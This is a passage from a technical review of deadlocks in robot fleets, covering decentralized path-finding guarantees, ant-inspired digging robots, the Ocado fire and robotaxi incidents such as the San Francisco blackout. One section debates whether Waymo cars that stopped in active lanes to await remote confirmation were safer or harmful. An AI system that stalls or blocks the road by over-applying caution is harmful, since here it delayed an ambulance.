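| CS-PIBT with a minimum probability for every move | No collisions; eventual arrival if moves are reversible | Extremely long jams | The same as CS-PIBT |
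| CS-PIBT with persistent priorities | No collisions | A top-priority robot that never arrives | Also each robot's travel time |
| The same, with late robots ranking moves by distance | No collisions; each robot arrives at least once on floors with suitable loops | Robots may never all be at their goals together | Also exact distances to the goal |
| CS-PIBT with repeat detection and a temporary fallback | No collisions | Undetected loops, recurring jams | Also a short history of nearby robots |
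| Complete search guided by the policy | No collisions; a solution whenever one exists | The search may take too long | Every robot's position and goal |

The last guarantee requires a search over the positions of all the robots. Like the original LaCAM, the version by Chang and Harabor is complete because it eventually tries every joint move, so it needs a record of what it has already tried. A robot that sees only its neighbours can't keep such a record, because a move at the other end of the building changes the fleet's configuration without changing anything the robot sees.

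If each robot ran its own copy of the search, the fleet would not need a central computer. It would still give up decentralized execution, because every copy would need the position and goal of every robot, and one lost message could make the copies disagree.

Veerapaneni accepts this drawback but argues that it is smaller than for most central planners, because the network can still run separately on each robot and only the search around it is central. He also writes that no decentralized method for this problem guarantees completeness. That seems too broad, because Okumura and colleagues mention DisCoF, a decentralized method that gets its completeness from a rule for swapping robots. The claim may still be true of robots with learned policies.

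### Progress without a central search

A fleet can still have a progress guarantee without a complete search. PIBT's theorem is the clearest example, because robots can coordinate by passing priorities and replies from neighbour to neighbour. *winPIBT* (2019) extends the method to planning several steps ahead. Its proof, like PIBT's, combines a condition on the floor layout with a rule that eventually gives each robot the highest priority. Sinhmar and colleagues' controller needs no messages, but it requires that robots can resolve every conflict by changing speed.

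Dead ends are the main obstacle to using PIBT's theorem in a real building, and a further traffic rule can deal with some of them. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) covers floors with a main area where PIBT's guarantee holds and dead-end branches shaped like trees. Robots get temporary priorities when they need to enter or leave a branch. The proof has three steps:

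1. A robot inside a branch can always get out to the main area.
2. PIBT then gets it to the entrance of the branch that contains its next destination.
3. Other robots may push it back out of that branch, but only a finite number of times, so it eventually arrives.

Under the paper's assumptions, the robots therefore complete any finite list of deliveries.

These protocols rank moves by distance, so a learned policy could take over only part of the decision, such as breaking ties or choosing moves until a robot is late. "Local" messages may also have to travel far. For example, if fifty robots fill a loop, a push may have to pass through all of them before the first can move.

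## Experiments with physical robots and evidence from warehouses

Physical robots slip, stall and react late, and most of the proofs and simulations described so far leave this out. The published trials of learned path-finding policies on real machines are small, like PRIMAL3's demonstration with eight robots. Researchers have learned more about how jams form and clear from groups of physical robots that follow simple hand-written rules, although these experiments don't test neural networks.

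### Ants and robots in a narrow tunnel

Fire ants dig tunnels so narrow that a few ants can block them. In *Collective clog control*, Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018) filmed groups of about 30 ants digging in wet glass particles for 48 hours. On average, 22% of the ants in drier soil and 31% in wetter soil never entered the tunnel. The rest shared the work very unequally. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all do the same amount and 1 if one ant does everything, averaged 0.75. In the first three hours, ants turned back without a load on 18% to 26% of trips, often because others were crowding the end of the tunnel.

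The idle ants could work when needed. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Collective clog control*, the researchers removed the five busiest diggers from each of three groups, and the remaining ants dug at least as fast per head as before. The ants that became the busiest diggers had made only about 10% of the visits before the removal.

Aguilar and colleagues then tested whether idleness and turning back would help robots. Two to four robots carried clumps of magnetic plastic balls out of a tunnel three robot widths across, which left little room for turning round. They followed one of three sets of rules:

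- *Active*: after dropping its load, a robot goes straight back to dig.
- *Reversal*: a robot also goes straight back, but gives up the trip if it can't reach the digging site within a set time.
- *Lorenz*: each robot has its own probability of going back in, copied from the ants' unequal workloads, so some robots rest much more than others.

With two or three robots, jams cleared quickly under the active, unequal-workload and reversal rules. With four robots under the active rules, two could block each other long enough for the third and then the fourth to run into them, until the jam filled the tunnel. Four robots delivered more loads per minute under either of the other two sets of rules. Unequal workloads made large jams rarer, and turning back made them shorter. There were only three trials per condition, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Even under the reversal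 rules, two robots dug faster than three or four, so turning back reduced the harm from crowding but did not make the extra robots useful.

In the accompanying simulation, turning back was essential. When two ants heading in meet two heading out in a tunnel two cells wide, they block it, and the deadlock lasts until one turns back.

A simpler model, for a tunnel one ant wide, shows why adding workers can slow the digging. Only the first ant to enter can reach the end, and any that follow get in its way when it returns. The average time for one successful trip is

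T = 1/(αv) + 2L/v + (m + 1)/S, with m = 2L / (1/α − v/S),

where L is the length of the tunnel, v the ants' speed, 1/α the average gap between ants entering, and S the rate at which a blocked ant turns round. The three terms are the wait for an ant to enter, the walk in and out, and the time lost while the digger and the m ants in its way turn round. Sending ants in more often shortens the wait but increases m. The trip time is lowest when

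1/α = v/S + √(2Lv/S).

With the values that Aguilar and colleagues simulated, the best gap is about 219 cells. The tunnel has only 20 cells, so it should usually hold one ant or none. The physical robots also did best with fewer than one robot in the tunnel on average, even though their tunnel was three robots wide. Aguilar and colleagues suspect this was because their rigid, oblong robots manoeuvred poorly in tight spaces.

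### Robots that learn when to rest

In a follow-up, *Toward Task Capable Active Matter*, Aina, Avinery and colleagues (2022) let three robots work out their own shares of the digging without exchanging messages. Each robot starts with a 100% probability of entering the tunnel. It raises this probability after a successful trip and lowers it after a failed one, with larger changes as the tunnel grows. A robot that decides not to enter rests for a minute.

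A robot that collides with another in the tunnel turns back with probability

0.6 / √L,

where L is the tunnel's current length in robot body lengths. This is 60% at the start, 30% at four body lengths and 19% at ten. Giving up costs more in a long tunnel because the robot has to repeat a longer journey. Each robot estimates the length from the turning of its wheels, which sometimes slip during collisions, so it averages old and new estimates.

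Aina and colleagues ran three trials of three hours for each set of rules. The adaptive robots dug out the most in every trial. They spent about 5% of the time in contact with one another in the tunnel, compared with more than 15% under the active rules or fixed rules for turning back. Their Gini coefficient rose to about 0.3, compared with 0.06 under the fixed rules. Robots with the same program had therefore settled into different roles, because chance successes and failures early on changed how often each one tried again, and the learning rule preserved those differences.

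The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning when to rest. The robots with fixed rules turned back after 80% of collisions however long the tunnel was, although in Aina and colleagues' simulations, low probabilities worked better in long tunnels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better formula for turning back. The robots that learned also learned very little compared with a neural network, because each adjusted only one probability by experience, using formulas designed by the researchers.

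Resting works well here because any robot can fetch any pellet. In a warehouse, a robot already carrying an order can't leave the trip to another robot. Operators could still hold back robots that have no load yet, much as some League of Robot Runners teams took robots out of service.

### Noise in a crowded arena

Random movement can also break up jams in open space, but it makes journeys longer. Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, studied robots that stop whenever another robot is in a 120-degree cone ahead of them. At each step, a robot draws a new heading from a bell curve centred on the direction of its goal. The standard deviation σ of this curve is the noise level.

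For small steps, noise makes the path longer by a factor of about e^(σ²/2). If two robots meet head-on, at least one must turn more than 60 degrees to get free. Let q be the probability that a robot's new heading is within 60 degrees of its goal direction. The pair then needs 1/(1 − q²) rounds of new headings on average. Putting numbers into these formulas shows the trade-off:

| Noise σ, in radians | In degrees | Extra path length | Average rounds to get free |
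|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 3% | about 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 29° | 13% | 14 |
| 0.75 | 43° | 32% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 57° | 65% | 2.0 |

In simulations of larger crowds, jams persisted and the robots reached almost no goals until the noise passed a sharp threshold, above which large jams dissolved. The robots reached the most goals just above this threshold, because more noise only made their paths longer. The threshold rose with the number of robots.

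Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 20 small wheeled robots in an arena 1.2 metres across, with six five-minute trials per setting. As in the simulations, the number of goals reached per second rose and then fell as they added robots or noise. The best of the noise levels they tried was the same in the arena as in the simulation for every group size except five robots, where it was 0.5 in the arena and 0.75 in the simulation.

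The physical robots had problems that the original simulations did not include. They were programmed to stop 20 centimetres from a neighbour, but communication delays reduced this to about 16. Some stalled because their motors couldn't overcome friction, and had to shake themselves free. Their speeds differed and changed as the batteries ran down. Liu and colleagues put the measured speeds and stopping distance into the matching simulations, so the agreement between simulation and experiment supports their account of jamming but was not a prediction. Each robot got its neighbours' positions from an overhead camera, so the experiment did not test the robots' own sensing.

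In simulation only, Liu and colleagues compared constant noise with a rule that adds noise only when another robot is in the way. Robots reached about twice as many goals with this rule as with constant noise. With few robots, the rule nearly matched a central planner, but its highest rate of reaching goals was only about 30% of the planner's. Per second of computing, it reached 80 times as many goals as the planner did at best. The planner was Cooperative A*, an older form of prioritized planning. Current planners such as PIBT are much faster, so local rules would probably have a smaller computing advantage over them.

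### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest physical trial with learned controllers took place on a motorway. In dense traffic, one driver may brake slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and eventually a car further back has to stop. This creates a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards through the traffic. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steady speed can absorb some of the wave.

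To test this, the research consortium CIRCLES put 100 partly automated cars among human drivers on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. The cars drove in the morning rush hour on five days, using controllers based on both mathematical models and AI tools, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The project's report to the US Department of Energy, *CIRCLES*, puts their local share of traffic at about 2% or more.

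Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the controllers the team trained by reinforcement learning. One was a single-agent policy, which learned to control one car rather than coordinate several. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the training used recorded journeys and information about traffic further ahead, so the cars did not rely entirely on what they could sense nearby. A system called the speed planner could suggest speeds, which a controller in each car turned into driving commands.

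A system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded the traffic and tracked individual vehicles, so researchers could measure how the speeds of ordinary cars changed near the automated ones. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), a study of learned speed limits on the same road, describes the camera system.

The most specific figure for the benefit is an energy saving of 15% to 20% for traffic near the controlled cars, reported in brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers. This is more than the project's general goal of 10%, but it does not apply to the whole motorway. The figure also depends on models the team used to estimate energy use, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025)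 acknowledges that the evaluation relies heavily on their accuracy.

It is also hard to tell how much the learned controllers contributed, because the team tested several combinations of speed planner and car controller. The cars differed too. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) reports that some makes gave the controller only part of their sensor data, and that some allowed only changes to the cruise-control settings rather than direct commands to accelerate. Some of the clearest evidence of smoothing comes from a hand-written controller. *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* reports that a single car using it dissipated stop-and-go waves in rush-hour traffic during the trial.

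The trial gives reasonably good evidence that a few automated cars can smooth the traffic around them, and weaker evidence that learning is needed. It tested only congestion. All cars on a carriageway travel in the same direction, so they can't meet head-on as robots do in a narrow aisle.

### Learned deadlock handling in simulated warehouses

Müller's dissertation on deadlocks among autonomous mobile robots is closer to warehouse conditions, but Müller tested learned controllers only in simulation. The tests compared policies trained with PPO and IMPALA against traditional rules for handling deadlocks and classical path-finding algorithms. IMPALA collects experience from many simulations at once and uses it to update one central network.

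The tests used seven families of grid layouts. Four consisted of small layouts that varied in features such as corridor length or passage position. Two were warehouses, one with slanted aisles in a fishbone pattern, and the last was a production hall. Müller then tested the approach in a separate simulator where robots move through continuous space instead of from cell to cell.

The learned policies did better than the rules in complex, congested layouts, especially after centralized training with decentralized execution. In simple layouts, or where robots had plenty of room, the rules remained competitive because they needed less computing. Robots with plenty of room can usually get past each other under a simple rule. Müller also concludes that learned policies need careful adaptation to each site. An operator would therefore have to pay for training and testing as well as for running the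 policy.

Robots running a policy trained in simulation may jam in new ways on a real floor. For example, a robot that can't tell a stalled neighbour from one that is giving way may keep waiting for it. The excavation and noise experiments suggest that such delays can change how many robots a space can hold, so success rates from simulation don't carry over directly.

### Amazon's DeepFleet

Amazon has far more data on real warehouse robots than any of these experiments produced. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, describes a set of models trained on movement data, including positions, goals and interactions, from hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon's warehouses worldwide. The models are meant to help coordinate and plan for whole fleets.

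Amazon built four versions to compare ways of representing a fleet:

- The *robot-centric* model works with the neighbourhoods of individual robots.
- The *robot-floor* model uses attention to relate the robots to the warehouse floor.
- The *image-floor* model treats the whole fleet as an image with several layers of information.
- The *graph-floor* model represents places and their connections as a graph and also tracks changes over time.

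The evaluation measured how well the models predicted the fleet's behaviour. The robot-centric and graph-floor models were the most promising, and both made good use of more data as they grew larger. Accurate predictions could help a planner route robots away from a crossing before it fills up, similar to the traffic-aware methods described earlier.

DeepFleet models the fleet as a whole, and its four versions are not controllers that each robot uses to choose its own moves. Even the robot-centric model, which takes in only one neighbourhood at a time, learned from fleet data to support planning, so its success would not show that decentralized execution works.

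When Amazon announced DeepFleet in July 2025, it said the system would improve the fleet's travel efficiency by 10%. This is a company forecast, and prediction scores can't confirm it, because a model could predict a jam perfectly without giving the planner a way to avoid it. Testing the claim would require comparing similar warehouses with and without DeepFleet, or switching it on and off in one warehouse while orders and robot numbers stay comparable.

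### The Ocado fire

Central control can also fail in practice. In the automated warehouses of Ocado, an online supermarket, a central system directs robots that drive on top of a grid of storage bins. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the warehouse in Erith, London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed it to a collision of three robots on the grid.

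London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended, and that about 800 staff had already left the building. The brigade was called at 12:42 and had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning. No one was hurt. Ocado put the damage at less than 1% of the grid, but the whole site stopped. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reported that orders were cancelled. The site usually handled around 150,000 orders a week, according to The Grocer.

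Ocado's statement does not explain why the robots collided. The planner may have sent them to the same place, or it may have planned safe moves that a robot failed to carry out because of a mechanical fault or a lost message. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage. The incident therefore does not prove a planning error, but it shows that robots can collide even when the system has a view of all of them. A proof that planned paths never cross rules out collisions only if the robots follow those paths.

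Three robots collided, but the fire stopped the rest of the fleet, so the shutdown, unlike the collision, was a common-cause failure.

### What operators don't publish

The fire became public because it brought fire engines and cancelled orders. If two robots block an aisle and a worker pushes one aside, customers probably won't notice. Amazon and Ocado do not publish how often their robots deadlock or staff have to step in. There is no public record of jams in a large warehouse fleet whose robots choose their moves with decentralized learned policies.

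Delivery figures can't replace these records. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots runs for 20 hours a day and has 20 deadlocks a day, each of which stops five robots for ten minutes until a worker clears it. The fleet loses about 17 of its 20,000 robot-hours, or less than 0.1%. Its throughput would look excellent even though staff had to enter the robot area 20 times. A fleet that cleared the same jams without help could have the same throughput.

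Short trials can't provide the missing evidence either. If deadlocks occur independently at a constant rate, the 3/N limit from the tests of learned barrier functions applies here too. After 100 hours without a deadlock, a fleet that runs 20 hours a day could still have about four deadlocks a week.

Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether central or decentralized control causes fewer jams in real warehouses. Even published jam rates could mislead if operators chose central control for their most crowded floors. A fair comparison would need deadlocks and manual interventions per robot-hour, along with the layout, robot density and workload at each site.

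## Robotaxi incidents

Warehouse operators can keep their jams private, but robotaxis get stuck on public streets, where passers-by film them. The videos and news reports describe a few striking events in detail. They don't show how often robotaxis jam, because people rarely film the many times two of them pass each other without trouble.

The reports also reveal little about learning, because a robotaxi's behaviour comes from neural networks, hand-written rules, maps and remote staff together, and no public report of an incident isolates a learned component. When two cars of one company meet, they are running the same software, and a flaw in one is normally a flaw in the whole fleet. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, explains in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* that engineers can patch the software and immediately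 update every car in the fleet.

In some incidents, cars got in one another's way. Others were common-cause failures, in which many cars depended on the same thing, such as a team of remote assistants. Several incidents involved both.

### Cars of one company in one another's way

In the summer of 2024, Waymo robotaxis returning at night to a rented car park in San Francisco kept the neighbours awake by honking at one another. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, had recently added a feature that honked when another car reversed too close. Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty* reports the company as saying that the feature had worked well in the city, but that it had not expected so much honking in its own car parks. Nearly every car that reversed towards a Waymo in the car park was another Waymo, and heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions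 of honking.

According to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024), Waymo announced a software update on 13 August, but the trouble returned that night. The company then said the update had stopped the honking in the car park but had led to a jam on the street outside. A resident's video shows six cars there, apparently stuck at the end of a line. Waymo installed a second fix the next day, and the resident said it seemed to work. The order of events isn't entirely clear, because the resident had posted a video of the confusion a week earlier. It is also unclear how a change to the horn could produce a queue. The feature, as Waymo describes it, was a simple rule, so the case isn't evidence against learned policies, but it does show that fixing one bad interaction between identical cars can create another.

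On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymos touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third, coming downhill, could not get past. KTVU reports that a man in a yellow vest eventually came to deal with the cars. The standoff is known from a TikTok video and a short statement by Waymo.

The third car was stuck in much the same way as a robot behind another that has parked for good. The cause is less clear for the first two, which may have been blocking each other or may have stopped because of the contact and waited for staff to check them. If they stopped because of the contact, a better rule for giving way could have prevented it but could not have freed the cars afterwards. Two copies of the same program attempting the same turn in the same place might well have made matching moves, as symmetrical robots do, but Waymo said only that it was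 looking into the incident. A commentator in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* argues that human drivers resolve such situations with eye contact and body language, while autonomous cars follow rigid rules that can make them hesitate when several meet. This is plausible, but the video can't confirm it.

A few days later, several Waymos stopped traffic in both directions in the city's South of Market district because one of them had trouble entering a garage and a queue formed behind it.

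In Atlanta, the problem began with the routes the cars took. In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive told the local station WSB-TV that groups of empty Waymos had been circling their cul-de-sac for a couple of weeks. One resident estimated that 50 cars had come through between six and seven one morning. A neighbour then put a child-safety sign in the road, which kept the cars from entering, and at one point eight of them were stuck trying to turn round.

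At 50 cars an hour, a new one arrives every 72 seconds, so eight can collect at a blockage in less than ten minutes. If the first car needs several attempts to turn, the next arrives before the first has finished and takes up some of the room it needs. Any one of these cars might have been harmless alone, but the routing sent them all to the same small street, much as robots that each choose the shortest route crowd into one aisle.

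The numbers come from residents, who also supplied videos. The station's reporter saw one Waymo, which had a person in the driver's seat. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026) also reports this. Waymo said it had already addressed "this routing behavior" but did not explain why the cars had gone there. Its statement confirms that the routing was the problem.

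### Cars from different companies

Austin, Texas, has become the main place where robotaxis from rival makers meet. In October 2026, a bystander filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a car from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox facing one another on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), reposted on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room and then came forward again, without resolving the standoff.

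The Cybercab's movements look like a livelock, though the account doesn't establish whether the cars returned to exactly the same positions. 凤凰网 blames the lack of a way for cars from different makers to negotiate who goes first. Herger (2026) offers a related explanation in *First Robotaxi Triell*: developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are consistent with separately trained policies having conflicting conventions. But three cars of the same make might also get stuck on a street that narrow. Someone would have to repeat the encounter with three identical cars to find out, and no company has published such a test.

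On 3 November 2026, Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted photographs of the car stopped between two Waymos, one nose to nose with it and the other close behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) is based only on Dowling's posts. According to Dowling, the Waymo in front had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane. A human driver in the Cybercab's place would have met the same obstacle, so the cause seems to have been one car's mistake rather than incompatible conventions.

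The second Waymo made the mistake harder to undo because the Cybercab could not back away until the Waymo behind it did, and nothing in that Waymo's own situation obviously required it to reverse. Both Waymos belonged to the same company, which could in principle have moved either one to free all three cars. Alvarez's article does not report how long the standoff lasted or how it ended, and it quotes neither Waymo nor Tesla.

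Such encounters are likely to become more common. Alvarez reports that the number of vehicles registered to Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas passed 1,000 in late October, and 凤凰网 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250. If two fleets share the same streets and both double in size, the number of encounters between them roughly quadruples.

### Twenty-three cars behind one van

In November 2026, a Tesla driver filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. According to Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, the van had apparently parked in the second lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it.

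A single Waymo would have stopped behind that van too, so the first stop was not a jam between robots. Stopping was a reasonable precaution for one car, but the other 22 ran the same software and made the same choice for the same reason. A human driver might have crossed the line briefly or turned off earlier after seeing the queue. In a mix of human-driven and robot cars, some drivers probably would have done so, and the queue would have stayed shorter.

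Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, describes the same pattern in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). He says that when Waymos travel in a long line and the first one "doesn't know what to do", the others also stop and block the road.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The best-documented incident began when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car first requests confirmation from a remote human assistant that it may proceed, and it stays where it is until the answer arrives.

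The answers came late that evening. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some cars stopped short of an intersection with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it and forced traffic to swerve around them.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

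Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped. One likely reason is that empty cars still had to cross dark intersections on their way back.

In the most serious known delay, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5:14 p.m., and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire in Chinatown. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie began texting Waymo's co-chief executive directly at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's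 *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

### Counting stops and counting cars

According to Waymo's filing, only 829 of its cars were in the area affected by the blackout at any time between noon and 11 p.m. A summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right. The larger figure is the number of stops, 1,593.

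| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent any time in the affected area |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes by those cars |
| At least 63 | Cases in which people had to retrieve a car |
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed that day |
| 42 | Separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles reported to the city |

The 829 cars made an average of 1.9 long stops each, so some stopped more than once. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area. The number of different cars that stalled is still unknown, but it is at most 829.

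The official definition of a stop covers only cars that "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo objects that it is not always possible to tell whether a car needed help without an expert review. It adds that its total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA's figure of 63 retrievals matches the remaining 4%, but some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

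The figure of 7,000 crossings comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, each on a separate crossing, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. Most individual decisions therefore went well, although the fleet blocked an ambulance and several buses that evening.

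Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, but the city has records of at least four such incidents. SFMTA expects its records to be incomplete because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. The city counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 reports mentioned more than one autonomous vehicle.

### How the help queue overflowed

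The cars were competing for remote assistants as well as for space on the road. Clearing the other Waymos off the street would not have helped a car that was still waiting for an assistant's answer. In this respect the blackout was a common-cause failure, although each car would have received a prompt answer if it had been the only one requesting help.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fleet's cars reach 160 dark traffic signals a minute and request help at 5% of them, and that the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute. The assistants can keep up with the resulting 8 requests a minute. If the share rises to 15%, perhaps because darkness and heavy traffic make intersections harder to judge, the cars send 24 requests a minute and the backlog grows by 14 a minute. After ten minutes, 140 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait 14 minutes for an answer.

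The assistants can keep up only while the share stays below 10/160, or 6.25%. Just below that limit, waits are usually tolerable, but above it they keep growing. This could explain how a fleet might cope for hours and then fail within minutes.

Growth slows eventually, because a car that is waiting doesn't reach any more signals. Let the fleet have 400 cars, each of which reaches a dark signal every two and a half minutes while it is moving. If W cars are waiting, the backlog stops growing when

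24 · (400 − W) / 400 = 10,

which gives W ≈ 233. More than half the fleet is then standing still, with an average wait of 23 minutes, even though cars need no help at 85% of the signals.

This calculation still assumes that waiting cars don't get in the way. Suppose that each request leads on average to b further requests, because a car stuck behind the waiting one also needs help. The original r requests a minute then become

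r + rb + rb² + … = r / (1 − b).

With r = 8 and b = 0.2, the total is 10, so the ordinary load already takes up all the assistants' time. With b = 0.4, the total is 13.3, and a backlog builds up even though only 5% of the cars at signals originally asked for help. The value of b also rises as waits get longer. A car that stops for 30 seconds may block nobody, but one that stops for 20 minutes on a busy street probably blocks several others. Long waits therefore create more requests, which make the waits even longer, and the backlog can outlast the original surge.

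Waymo has not published the figures needed to apply this model to the real evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 7,000 crossings had led to requests within three hours, there would have been 39 requests a minute, and 70 assistants would have had nearly two minutes for each. But the assistants presumably work in shifts and also help cars in other cities, so fewer than 70 were probably available. The time a request takes is also not public.

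The mobile network may have contributed too. A Waymo spokesperson said that the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). In its blog post and later filing, the company attributed the delays to the volume of requests. If poor connections made each request take longer, the assistants could handle fewer requests just as demand rose, and hiring more assistants would solve only part of the problem.

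### Untangling cars that block each other

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discusses pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith speculates that clearing such gridlock may require freeing certain cars first or several at once, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Smith also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone.

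The order in which an assistant answers requests can greatly affect the total delay. Suppose two cars are waiting and each answer takes a minute. One car blocks nobody, while the other has nine robotaxis behind it that could drive on as soon as it moved. If the assistant starts with the car that blocks nobody, the eleven cars lose 21 minutes in total (1 + 10 · 2). In the opposite order, they lose 12 minutes (10 · 1 + 2). An assistant who handles requests in order of arrival, without knowing which cars are blocking others, will often choose the worse order.

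If the cars in an intersection form a closed ring, permission to proceed doesn't help any of them. One has to back out, and the car behind it may have to reverse first. An assistant who sees only one car's surroundings can't work out which car should move first. The company is in touch with all its cars and could search for a way out as a central planner does in a warehouse, but it wouldn't control any human-driven cars in the same intersection.

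It isn't known how many of the 1,593 stops happened this way. Waymo says its total includes cars waiting behind other stationary vehicles, which suggests that some did, but it does not say how many of the vehicles in front were Waymos.

Smith also argues that a car arguably isn't level 4, as companies claim, if it pauses in an active lane to wait for help in a way that a human driver would not. A level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without a human driver. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, defended the stops to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell as safer than driving on aimlessly. The disagreement resembles the one about shields that replace every dangerous move with a wait. A stationary car avoids causing a crash at that moment, but here it put the patient waiting for the ambulance at risk.

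### What Waymo changed

Waymo explained in its blog post that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The system had worked in smaller outages. Each check takes an assistant only a few seconds, which is manageable for a handful of cars, but hundreds of cars requesting checks during the same blackout can overload the whole team.

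The filing describes two fixes. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so the cars have more information and send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

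In the invented example, cutting the share of cars that request help from 15% to below 6.25% would be enough. The filing does not give the size of the real reduction. The change also removes a safety check when intersections are especially confusing. Riggs argues in Mass Transit's article that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them drive without this check. The crossings that went smoothly partly support his view, but they don't show how often an assistant stopped a car from making a mistake.

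Both fixes deal with dark traffic lights. A flood, an earthquake or a mobile network failure could fill the same queue with different requests, so the order in which assistants handle them still matters. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems and more training for hotline staff. It is unclear from SFCTA's summary whether the triage prioritizes cars that block others.

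### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, and China then paused licensing. The scale suggests a common cause, such as a server fault or a bad software update, which can stop cars all over a city at once. Cars that block one another can spread a jam only along the streets where they meet. The fire at Ocado's warehouse similarly stopped robots that weren't involved in the collision. The number of cars alone doesn't show which shared system failed, or whether any of the cars then blocked others.

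The incidents in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 had more mixed causes. KQED reports that before the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. After the show, dozens stalled in the crowds and traffic, and shuttle buses could not get through. Gazetteer SF describes videos of long lines of Waymos, some stuck in a roundabout.

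*Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Waymo blamed severe congestion, large crowds and unplanned road closures. Some stalled cars drove off once the traffic cleared. Others ran out of battery while idling, and crews had to tow them.

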